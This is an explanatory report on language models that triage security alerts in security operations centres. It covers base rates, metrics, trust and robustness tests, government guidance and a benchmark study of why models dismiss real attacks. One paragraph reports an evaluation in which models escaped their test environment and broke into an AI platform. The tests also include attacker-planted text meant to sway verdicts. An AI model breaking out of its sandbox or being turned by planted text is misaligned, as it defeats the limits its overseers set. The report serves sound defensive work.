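# Language models that triage security alerts: requirements for trustworthiness, robustness and human review

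## How alerts are triaged and where the model comes in

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions. Most of its work starts from alerts, the records that detection tools create when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Large organisations receive far more alerts than their analysts can investigate, and nearly all of them turn out to be harmless, so the first step is triage, which means deciding whether to dismiss each alert or escalate it for investigation. Analysts used to triage alerts by hand or with simple scripts. Many SOCs now give part of this work to large language models, which can read an alert, search the logs and write up a verdict. In some deployments, no person sees the alerts that the model dismisses.

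### The path of one alert

Certutil is a built-in Windows program for managing certificates that can also convert a file into plain text characters. Attackers use that feature to disguise data before they steal it. When someone runs certutil, the computer writes a log record with the program's name and the full command line. A detection rule is a standing query over such records, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reprints one for this case in Sigma, a widely used open format. It fires when the program is certutil and the command line contains "-encode". The rule carries a severity (medium), a label for the attack technique, and a warning from its maintainers that legitimate use will set it off. Sigma rules of this type test each record alone, so the rule fires whether the command is new or a backup script has run it every night for a year.

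The alert then goes to the SIEM, the system that collects logs and alerts and lets analysts search them. The alert itself contains little information. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed four years of network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, where each alert held a timestamp, the network addresses involved, a category and some metadata. When an attacker scanned 200 machines, though, the monitoring tool wrote one summary alert that left out the list of targets. Analysts could rebuild the list from the connection logs, but the centre kept those for only two years.

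A tier-1 analyst opens the alert and checks which program launched certutil, what file it encoded, and whether this account normally does such things. If the answers are reassuring, the analyst dismisses the alert with a verdict and perhaps a reason. Otherwise, the analyst escalates it to tier 2, which opens a full investigation.

Confirmed attacks and dismissed alerts leave very different records. NCSA's analysts wrote forensic reports on the 227 successful attacks that NCSA found over twenty years, though only 54% of the reports established when the attack began. The reasons why alerts were harmless were often not recorded, and Yang and colleagues had to reconstruct them by going through the alert categories with two SOC analysts. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a dismissed alert may get no further review.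 Analysts therefore tend to discover a wrong dismissal only when something else exposes the attack.

One NCSA case shows how a real attack appears in the alert queue. In November 2021 an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password. The break-in, at 03:42, raised no alert. Two minutes later the server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds, and the first alert fired. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11 and cut the server off, by which time it had produced about 1,100 alerts. About a month earlier the same attacker had set off five alerts by scanning the network. Nobody acted on them, which is understandable given that NCSA's automatic blocker stopped 721,169 attacking addresses in the 578 days of monitoring around this attack.

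### Why nearly all alerts are harmless

NCSA's network monitor raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 24,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. In the later period, the automatic blocker dealt with 44.9% of them, leaving 13,764 a day for a SOC of nine people. At one minute per alert, reviewing these would take 229 hours of work a day.

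Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period by cause:

- **True attacks**, in which the attacker got in or did damage: 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%.
- **Attack attempts**, in which a real attacker tried and failed: 27%, nearly all of them network scans.
- **Benign triggers**, in which the rule fired correctly and the activity had a legitimate reason: 49%.
- **Unknown**: 24%.

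Benign triggers differ from strict false positives, in which a faulty rule fires on something it was never meant to match. At NCSA, security firms that the centre had hired to probe its network caused 2.7 million benign triggers. Another 1.4 million came from research partners' websites running on NCSA machines, which looks just like a hijacked server. The most persistent "attacker" in the data set, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and not documented. Such alerts don't contain the innocent explanation, so whoever triages them has to know the organisation or know where to find that information.

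The figures have several limitations. More than a third of the benign triggers were notices that logging had failed, which are hardly suspicious activity. The quarter classed as unknown may contain attacks that the SOC missed. The 0.01% figure is based on only three attacks, and the database break-in accounted for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two produced 13 between them, or about one alert in 1.1 million. NCSA runs an unusually open research network, and the data exclude alerts from software on individual machines. The share of alerts that come from attacks could easily be ten times higher or lower at another SOC, but it would still be very small.

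Analysts and models that triage alerts also cannot catch attacks that trigger no relevant alert. Of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four raised no relevant network alert, and NCSA heard of them from account owners or other outside channels.

### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when intrusions are this rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Its example is a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, it produces one false alarm a day, so two alarms in three are real. If the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, the detector produces 100 false alarms a day alongside the same two real ones, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

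The general form is Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alarm | harmless)]

Here P(attack) is 0.00002 and P(harmless) is 0.99998, so the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, catching all attacks instead of 70% raises that share only from 58% to 66%.

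Axelsson expected operators to lose faith in a detector once half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had tested it in computer security. SOCs have since kept using detectors with a much higher share of false alarms, so his claim was too pessimistic if read as a prediction that people would switch the detectors off.

He also used the formula to calculate the probability that an event is harmless when no alarm sounds, which matters more for dismissals. This probability stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate. Even with a detector that never sounds, 99.998% of events without an alarm are harmless. The same reasoning applies when a model dismisses an event.

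### Measuring triage

Suppose 10,000 alerts reach triage and 20 of them come from real attacks. This 0.2% share is twenty times the NCSA share, chosen to keep the numbers readable. A reasonably careful system escalates 800 alerts, including 16 of the 20 from attacks, and dismisses the other 9,200. The table compares it with two systems that do no work.

| Measure | Definition | Careful system | Dismiss everything | Escalate everything |
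|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of escalated alerts that are attack alerts | 2% (16 of 800) | Undefined | 0.2% |
| Recall | Share of attack alerts escalated | 80% (16 of 20) | 0% | 100% |
| Miss rate | Share of attack alerts dismissed | 20% (4 of 20) | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless share of dismissals | Share of dismissed alerts that are truly harmless | 99.96% (9,196 of 9,200) | 99.80% | Undefined |
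| Share sent to analysts | Escalated alerts as a share of all alerts | 8% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | 92.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Dismissing every alert gives the best accuracy and the smallest workload. Those dismissals are also 99.80% correct, which is within 0.2 percentage points of the rate for a system that catches four in five attack alerts. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that more than 99% of its product's dismissals were correct even if the product detected nothing. High agreement with analysts is also weak evidence, because analysts dismiss nearly everything too. Only recall and the miss rate reveal that a system catches no attacks, and measuring them requires knowing which alerts were attacks, including among those dismissed.

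Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common attacks are in the test. Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark in which models triage 1,247 alerts, of which 225, or 18%, relate to attacks. A model that escalates 90% of attack alerts and 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of 95% on that mix, but below 1% at NCSA's 0.01%. The F1 score, which many papers report, has the same problem because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Recall doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks, although it does depend on which attacks the test contains.

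Even the miss rate can mislead, because it counts alerts rather than attacks. The three NCSA attacks of the later period produced 1,114 alerts, 1,101 of them from the database break-in. A system that escalated those 1,101 and dismissed the other 13 would have had a miss rate of 1.2%, but analysts would have seen no sign of two of the three attacks. Conversely, a system could dismiss 1,000 of the database alerts and still give analysts about a hundred chances to notice the break-in. A SOC therefore needs a separate count of attacks in which every alert was dismissed.

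### Assistant, ranker, decider

A language model can enter this process in three roles. As an assistant, it gathers and summarises evidence, and an analyst decides. As a ranker, it orders the queue so that analysts start with the alerts most likely to matter. As a decider, it dismisses some alerts itself and passes on the rest. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies and divides the research into four similar categories. Filtering removes alerts before an analyst sees them, prioritisation ranks them, and generative tools help analysts interpret them. The fourth category, correlation, groups related alerts into incidents, which a model can then work on in any of the three roles.

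The roles differ mainly in who can notice a mistake. A person with the alert open reads an assistant's summary and can notice if it is poor, but nobody sees a decider's mistaken dismissal unless the SOC reviews a sample of its dismissals. The harm comes from the verdict, so it can occur even with the many products that can only read data and cannot change anything on the network.

Rankers look safer than deciders only if the team gets to the end of the queue, and many teams don't. In Prophet Security's *One-Third of Security Alerts Go Uninvestigated as AI Adoption Grows* (2026), a survey of 250 professionals, respondents left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Dropzone AI puts the share at 55%, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. A ranker that places an attack at the bottom of such a queue has in effect dismissed it. These backlogs are also the best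 argument for deciders, because the alerts a model dismisses would often have gone uninvestigated anyway. Sixty per cent of Prophet Security's respondents said that an alert they never investigated later became a material incident. Both companies sell AI systems that investigate alerts, so they have an interest in reporting large backlogs.

Most adoption figures for 2026 come from surveys with vendor backing, including the broadest, run by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools and that 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Most of the use is by individuals, without consistent checking. This seems to match the assistant role, which is almost certainly the most common of the three. Prophet Security found 40% using AI in daily SOC work and another 56% evaluating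 or piloting it.

Estimates vary widely for the use of agents, meaning models that carry out an investigation over many steps on their own. In Dropzone AI's survey, 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigation. Strike48, which sells such agents, surveyed 100 security leaders in May for *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), and 36% had agents in production for a single use case. Its second survey of the year, of 534 leaders, put deployment at 74%, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Some of that increase may be real, but the second sample was five times larger and may have drawn on different kinds of organisation. The research firm Gartner expects 70% of large SOCs to *pilot* agents by 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), so it and Strike48 are almost certainly counting different things.

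These surveys give no separate adoption figure for ranking. The closest figure is from Strike48's survey in May, in which 60% of respondents named alert triage and prioritisation as a task they would automate first.

The best available proxy for how many SOCs use deciders, models that dismiss alerts without a person seeing them, is how much autonomy teams allow. In Strike48's second survey, 47% of respondents had people carry out or pre-approve the agent's actions, 23% let agents act within set boundaries, and 30% claimed high or full autonomy. Those answers cover every kind of action, from dismissing an alert to disconnecting a machine, so they don't directly measure the use of deciders. In May, only 22% had been ready to fully automate even the most basic tier-1 tasks. A fair guess is that between a fifth and a third of the organisations Strike48 surveys use deciders, and the share across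 all SOCs is probably lower.

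## What trustworthy and robust mean for this task

A SOC that lets a model dismiss alerts has to decide how far to rely on verdicts that nobody will check. A system is trustworthy for this job if evidence about its errors justifies that reliance. It is robust if its errors stay within known bounds when the inputs change, whether a colleague renamed a log field or an attacker chose a misleading file name.

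A system can be robust without being trustworthy, or the reverse. A model might miss few attacks under almost any conditions, but a SOC that has never measured how many it misses has no grounds for relying on it. Another SOC might have carefully measured a model that stops working when one log source changes format, so its reliance is justified only until that change. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper with no experiments, bases reliance on the system's demonstrated competence, the evidence it provides and the consequences of its errors. Consequences matter because a miss rate that is tolerable for adware may be unacceptable for stolen administrator passwords.

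### Why a headline accuracy is not enough

Stellar Cyber, which sells a security platform, announced in 2026 that its triage agent had reached the same verdict as human analysts on 99.7% of 138,475 alerts. The alerts came from 124 days of customer trials, according to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*. The agent and the analysts therefore disagreed on about 415 alerts. If attacks caused 0.01% of the alerts, as at NCSA, there would be about 14 attack alerts, and the agent could have disagreed with the analysts on all of them.

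The 0.01% is a hypothetical share, and the real one was probably higher. Stellar Cyber's agent escalated 15% of the alerts as true positives, and the company describes its models as trained on phishing patterns, so the mix was probably very different from NCSA's network alerts. The general calculation is simple. If a system is right on a share A of all alerts, and attacks cause a share p of them, then

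highest possible miss rate = (1 − A) ÷ p, up to a maximum of 100%.

A system with 99.7% accuracy could be missing every attack if attacks make up 0.3% or less of its alerts. It could be missing up to 30% of attacks if they make up 1% of alerts, and up to 2% if they make up 15%. The same accuracy is therefore fairly reassuring in a SOC where many alerts are attacks, but nearly worthless in one where very few are.

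Even this calculation treats the analysts' verdicts as correct, so if the analyst and the model both dismiss a real attack, the trial counts that as agreement. The announcement relies on reports that customers submitted at the end of their trials, and it is unclear from the announcement whether analysts saw the model's verdict before giving their own. If they did, some of the 99.7% may reflect analysts going along with the model.

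Academic accuracy figures have a related weakness, since they count serious and minor errors equally. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) reports 94.2% accuracy at grading alerts as low, medium, high or critical. Grading a critical alert as low reduces that figure by the same amount as grading a medium alert as high, although only the first error is likely to end in a missed attack.

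### Eight requirements and their tests

A SOC can replace the single figure with requirements that it tests separately. The thresholds below are examples, and each SOC has to set its own based on how much harm a missed attack would do.

| Requirement | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded miss rate for each attack type | Send the system alerts from known attacks, mixed with ordinary ones | The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is below 5% for every type |
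| Verdicts tied to retrieved records | Compare each claim in a sample of dismissals with the records the model fetched, then alter the decisive record and rerun | Records support every claim, and the verdict changes when the decisive record does |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | Group verdicts by stated confidence and find the share that were correct | Each group is at least as accurate as its stated confidence, within every alert type |
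| Same verdict on repeated runs | Run each alert ten times on an unchanging copy of the logs | All ten runs agree for 99% of alerts, and any split sends the alert to an analyst |
| Resistance to attacker-written text | Run each attack alert with and without planted text | No planted text turns an escalation into a dismissal |
| Authority limited from outside the model | Make the model attempt dismissals that it has no permission to make | The SIEM rejects every attempt |
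| Complete record of each decision | Ask someone uninvolved to reconstruct old dismissals from the stored record | They can identify the evidence, model version and permission behind each one |
| Escalation when a component fails | Block log searches, return partial results and interrupt the model | The system dismisses none of the affected alerts |

Miss rates, calibrated confidence, cited records and a full decision history are the evidence that justifies relying on the model. Tests that repeat runs, plant text in the model's input and break components show whether its errors stay within bounds. Limits on what the model may do on its own contain the damage when it is still wrong.

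The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), tells organisations to test tools in their own environment before production use, and to include noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity in the tests. It does not consider vendor claims and demonstrations sufficient evidence.

### Measuring misses and confidence

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a low miss rate. If a system's true miss rate is m, the chance that it escalates all of n independent attack alerts is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, which is 14% for 20 alerts. To show a miss rate below 5%, the SOC needs 59 alerts without a miss, or 93 with at most one. It needs 299 without a miss to show a rate below 1%.

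Those numbers apply to each attack type separately, because pooling can hide a serious weakness. A system that escalates all of 900 scanning alerts but only half of 100 stolen-password alerts has an overall miss rate of 5%, even though its miss rate for stolen passwords is 50%.

Few SOCs have enough real attacks for this, and NCSA's later data contained only three. A SOC can add test alerts with known answers to the live queue (seeded alerts) or hire people to carry out attacks. Variety matters as much as volume, because 59 alerts from one replayed script are closer to one test than to 59.

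The tests should also include whole attacks, so that the SOC can count lost cases, meaning attacks in which the system dismissed every alert. Suppose the miss rate is 10% and an attack raises three alerts. If the errors are independent, the system loses 0.1% of such attacks. But the errors may share a cause, such as mistaking the attacker's address for an approved scanner's. In the worst case, the system then loses 10% of these attacks, and tests on single alerts would not reveal the difference.

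Confidence needs similar care. The usual summary, which *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* also proposes, is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts verdicts into groups by stated confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in the group and N is the total. A low value means that stated confidence matches observed accuracy on average. At low attack rates this is easy to achieve without detecting anything. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, a model that calls every alert harmless with 99.99% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

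A decider therefore needs good calibration, but its confidence score must also separate attack alerts from harmless ones. The SOC can check this by measuring the miss rate at the threshold it plans to use for dismissals. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* recommends against automatic dismissal unless confidence is high, but that rule doesn't help if the model is confident about the attacks it misses. The paper also suggests that the model give a reason for its uncertainty, such as missing data, conflicting signals or an unfamiliar kind of alert. This seems more useful because the SOC can then run another search when a log is missing, or send the alert to an analyst when signals conflict.

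### Evidence and records

If the model dismisses the certutil alert because the nightly backup script ran the command, its verdict should point to the log record that names the script as the parent program, and the model must have fetched that record during this investigation. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners, cautions that agents with search tools may still rely on what the model learned in training, often without any indication in the output. The model could then rely on a general belief that backup software uses certutil instead of searching this machine's logs.

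A reviewer can catch citations to searches the system never ran by comparing the verdict's citations with the list of searches it ran. A tester can also alter the evidence to check whether the verdict depends on it. If the tester replaces the script's record with one for an unknown program and the model still dismisses the alert, the verdict did not depend on the cited record.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a label without an explanation is unsuitable for triage, however fast, because analysts cannot audit it. Their system gives three to five short reasons with each verdict. These reasons help an analyst follow the verdict, but the model writes them itself, so an auditor also needs the underlying log records.

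The stored record should hold the alert as it arrived, the model version and instructions, every search and its results, the verdict with its confidence, and the rule that permitted the dismissal. It needs copies of the search results because the original logs expire, as NCSA's connection logs did after two years. Storing these records costs money, and the Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that agent logs grow large and repetitive. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, which prevents a faulty or hijacked model from altering the evidence of its mistakes.

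### Repeated runs

Language models can return different verdicts on the same alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this variation to randomness in the model, differences in the context it receives and changes in its surroundings. A tester can isolate the randomness by working from a fixed copy of the logs. The tester can then change one harmless detail at a time, such as the order of the records or the name of a machine, to see whether the verdict changes.

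The agencies suggest evaluating agents in general with techniques such as drawing several outputs and selecting the best, to show everything the agent can do. For dismissals, the worst of ten runs is more informative, because each alert normally gets only one run in live use, and that run could be as bad as the worst of the ten.

A SOC could also require three matching runs before it accepts a dismissal. If the model dismisses a particular attack alert in 30% of runs, the chance of three dismissals in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%. This triples the computation and does not catch systematic errors, since a model that misreads an alert every time will dismiss it three times. Consistency also does not measure correctness, since a system that dismisses every alert is perfectly consistent.

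Attackers can also write some of the text the model reads, such as file names and command lines. Testing whether planted text changes the model's verdict requires pairs of alerts that differ only in that text, so that nothing else could explain a different verdict.

### Limits and failures

An instruction in the prompt only weakly limits what the model can do, because a model that misjudges an alert can also misjudge the instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval, and they want agents to be unable to change their own privileges. In triage, this means separate software checks each dismissal against written rules that the model cannot edit.

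Limits set outside the model can also fail. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an OpenAI evaluation in which models left their test environment, partly through an unknown flaw in third-party software, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had given those models a hacking task and switched off the usual safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often a triage model would do this. It does show that testers should try to break through the boundary as well as confirm that it exists.

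Component failures are probably far more common. If a log search times out and the software passes an empty result to the model, the model may conclude that nothing suspicious happened. The system has to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents, by default, stop and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios.

With that default, a one-hour outage at NCSA's later alert rate would send about 570 extra alerts to a team of nine. An attacker who could trigger such outages could hide an intrusion among the extra alerts. The SOC needs a plan for outages, such as holding low-severity alerts until the search works again, and it should rehearse the plan before it relies on the model.

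### How official texts compare

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One of them is "valid and reliable", which includes robustness. Because the framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI, it gives a SOC categories for its requirements but doesn't set a maximum miss rate.

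NIST's December 2025 draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) names sifting alerts and separating threats from noise as a use of AI in defence, and warns that AI can give confident but incorrect answers. Its core is a set of tables that rank cybersecurity outcomes by priority from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, describes the contents as recommended considerations, not requirements, but adds that regulators and customers tend to look favourably on organisations that follow such guidance.

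NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026 but has not finalized it. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the new name follows an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

NIST also intends to revise its incident-response guidance and is considering a part on malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This separate plan could matter more for missed attacks. If a model wrongly dismisses an alert, the damage can be serious even when nobody has attacked the model, so a SOC could reasonably treat the dismissal as such an incident and investigate the model along with the intrusion.

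The guidance from Australia and its partners comes closest to the eight requirements. It covers source references, logging, outside control of approvals, filters for malicious instructions and escalation under uncertainty. The Australian Signals Directorate also lists questions for vendors, including how the product communicates low confidence and what it does when a data source becomes unavailable. The agency advises buyers to ask for operational evidence on false negatives, but it sets no maximum and does not ask for results by attack type. A standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency takes a similar approach to records, requiring government bodies to be able to trace accountability back to an agent's actions.

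The Five Eyes agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and they reserve human approval for actions such as system resets and deleting critical records. This guidance is hard to apply to dismissals, which seem low-risk because an analyst can reopen the alert. Analysts rarely have a reason to do so, and if the alert was real, the attacker keeps working. The Australian Signals Directorate's example of good practice describes a SOC gradually gaining confidence in a platform's ability to suppress false positives, which suggests that the agency does not mean to rule out all dismissals. A sensible reading is that the risk depends on the alert, and that a SOC should classify dismissals by what a missed attack could do.

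The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is binding law, but the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most triage tools are probably not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure and utilities. Under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so a triage tool in a power company's SOC would probably not fall into this category. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. A tool that also monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour, for example to find insider threats, might still be high-risk under the separate heading for employment.

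Articles 14 and 15 are useful as a benchmark even where they do not apply. Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and resilient to both faults and deliberate manipulation. The system's instructions must state its accuracy metrics. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and that they remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated verdict without checking it. People can override a dismissal only if they see it, so a SOC that wanted to meet this standard would have to review at least some of the alerts its model dismissed.

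### What security leaders ask for

Strike48's survey of 534 leaders also provides a list from the buyers' side. The five most common requirements for trusting an agent with autonomy, as Infosecurity Magazine reports them, were:

- evidence that the agent has stayed accurate in the organisation's own systems (57%)
- a complete audit trail covering what the agent did and which data it used (53%)
- limits that software enforces, since instructions alone may not hold (46%)
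- a clearly defined scope for each agent (44%)
- a dependable way to reverse whatever the agent does (40%)

The audit trail, technical enforcement and defined scope fit the tests above and the government guidance well. Strike48's president, Tim Leehealy, also argues for narrow jobs and fixed workflow steps, and blames most of the distrust on immature use of the models. His company sells such workflows, but external limits on authority would require much the same design.

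The survey's top five conditions do not include resistance to manipulation or safe behaviour during failures. Respondents may have ranked these lower, or the survey may not have offered them as answers. The top five mostly concern how an agent performs in normal operation, so a SOC could meet them without learning how the agent behaves under attack.

Evidence of accuracy over time also depends on what the SOC measures. Where attacks are as rare as at NCSA, a model could dismiss alerts for a year without receiving any from most types of attack. Its record would show that it recognises harmless alerts, but the SOC would still have to test it on attacks to learn its miss rate.

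## How the model investigates an alert and why it dismisses real attacks

A model investigates an alert by running a few searches and then giving a verdict. It can make mistakes at any point, but published tests suggest that many incorrect dismissals begin with the searches. The model looks in the wrong place, finds nothing and takes that as evidence that there was no attack.

### One investigation, step by step

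Suppose an attacker runs a tool that requests thousands of likely page addresses from a web server, hoping to find one that should be private. The server answers most requests with an error, and a detection rule raises alerts about the errors.

The model first reads the alert, which gives the time, the server, the sender's network address and the page requested. The alert may also name the program that sent the request. Some attack tools identify themselves by name, so this can be enough to recognize an attack.

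Otherwise the model chooses a search. In ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built, it can list related alerts by rule, machine and time, or look up all records that mention an address or user name. It can also count alerts by field and look for spikes or rare combinations. A poor choice of search can lead to the wrong verdict. In one of their tests, a model investigating a scan like this one searched for the page address. The scanning tool had requested that page only once, so the search returned only the original alert, and the model dismissed the alert. A search for the sender's address would probably have found the other requests.

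Software runs the search and passes the result to the model, usually in shortened form, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, limited each database query to five rows. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, had the model summarise long results before continuing. Without the summaries, GPT-4o reached its text limit in 11 of 25 investigations. Either way, the model bases its decision on an extract from the logs.

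The model keeps searching until it judges the evidence sufficient or reaches a limit on the number of searches. Most designs don't check whether it has looked in enough places before it stops. It then gives a verdict with a justification. Some systems also let it answer "uncertain", which a SOC would normally treat as an escalation.

### Five approaches on the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues took four days of logs from a simulated company network in which an attacker scanned a web server and gained higher privileges on a machine. They replayed the logs through a working SIEM, so each model had to find its own evidence, as an analyst would. They compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and the same search tools.

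| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches and reasons after each result about what to do next | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 51.1% |
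| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 | 70.2% |

The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other totals in the paper. Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, missed the fewest attack alerts and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It used about 5,000 tokens per alert, compared with 33,000 for CoVe.

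Most of the missed attack alerts could have been caught, since only 26 of the 225 were missed by all five approaches. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have caught the other 199 (88%), but it would have sent 27% of all alerts to analysts. Only three attack alerts were identical to a harmless log line apart from the time and process number.

The attacks in the sample were also noisy. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have missed five attack alerts, or 2.2%, with no false alarms. The models had no access to this pattern, and in a real network, broken links and faulty programs produce similar errors. Still, ALERT-BENCH mostly measures whether a model recognises web scanning, and its miss rates may not carry over to quieter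 attacks.

### Empty searches taken as evidence

The model dismissed attack alerts far more often when its searches returned no records. With ReAct, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned anything and 30.3% when at least one did. The corresponding figures were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. For harmless alerts, the dismissal rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between the two cases.

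Across the five approaches, the models dismissed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, and attacks had caused 211 of these (18.4%). Attacks caused 18.0% of all alerts in the test, so these dismissals were no more reliable than dismissing alerts at random. In a SOC with as few attacks as NCSA's, nearly all such dismissals would be correct, so it would be hard to notice that the models were dismissing alerts without checking any records.

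Searching more did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned results, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The model seems to have become more confident after each empty result that the alert was harmless, although wrong search terms could equally have been the cause.

These figures show an association, and Tsegai and colleagues did not test the cause by changing the search results. Alerts that lead to empty searches may also be harder in other ways. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both systems found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79, which supports the idea that the empty results matter. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records much more often.

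An empty search result can be good evidence about the exact thing the model searched for. For example, a complete login record with no logins from abroad is good evidence that the account wasn't accessed from abroad. But an empty result is poor evidence when the model guessed the search term or time window. The SOC's protections against failed searches don't catch a wrong guess, because the search itself ran correctly. One quick check would be to search for related alerts and see whether the results include the original alert. If they don't, the machine name or time window is probably wrong.

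Empty results also help explain why dismissals were based on less evidence than escalations. ReAct made an average of 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. For CoVe, the averages were 1.68 and 2.55. Self-Consistency and Self-Refine also made fewer successful searches before dismissals, and only Direct-Prompt showed no difference. When empty searches are included, the number of searches before the two verdicts differed by at most 25%. None of the five designs required a more thorough search before dismissal.

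### Reviewing a verdict in the same context

Having the model review its verdict before submitting it reduced accuracy in ALERT-BENCH. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors but making 79 correct verdicts wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 errors but making 132 correct verdicts wrong.

Self-Refine's review mostly turned dismissals into escalations. This added 57 false alarms, yet the model caught six fewer attack alerts than before the review. With CoVe's review, the model caught 54 fewer attack alerts and raised about as many additional false alarms.

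A likely reason is that the reviewer had little new evidence and could see the reasoning that had led to the first verdict. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model retrieved no new record during the review and only reinterpreted what it had already read. The experiment covered one model and two ways of prompting a review. A newer model might review itself better, but a SOC should measure that before relying on it.

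### AIDA, the proposed remedy

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) around these failures. It divides the investigation between three model roles and one piece of ordinary software:

1. The Strategist decides what to search for, with a limit of five searches per round. The Executor, which is not a language model, runs the searches and marks each as successful, empty or failed.
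2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it.
3. The Adversary sees the alert, the verdict and the records, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that a record contradicts the verdict or that important evidence is missing.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the records. It then decides the case or asks for another round, up to a maximum of three.

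The Judge escalates an alert only if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It dismisses an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation, or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

In one example, the Strategist found seven successful logins to one mailbox within three minutes and concluded, with 95% confidence, that an attacker was using the account. The Adversary replied that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

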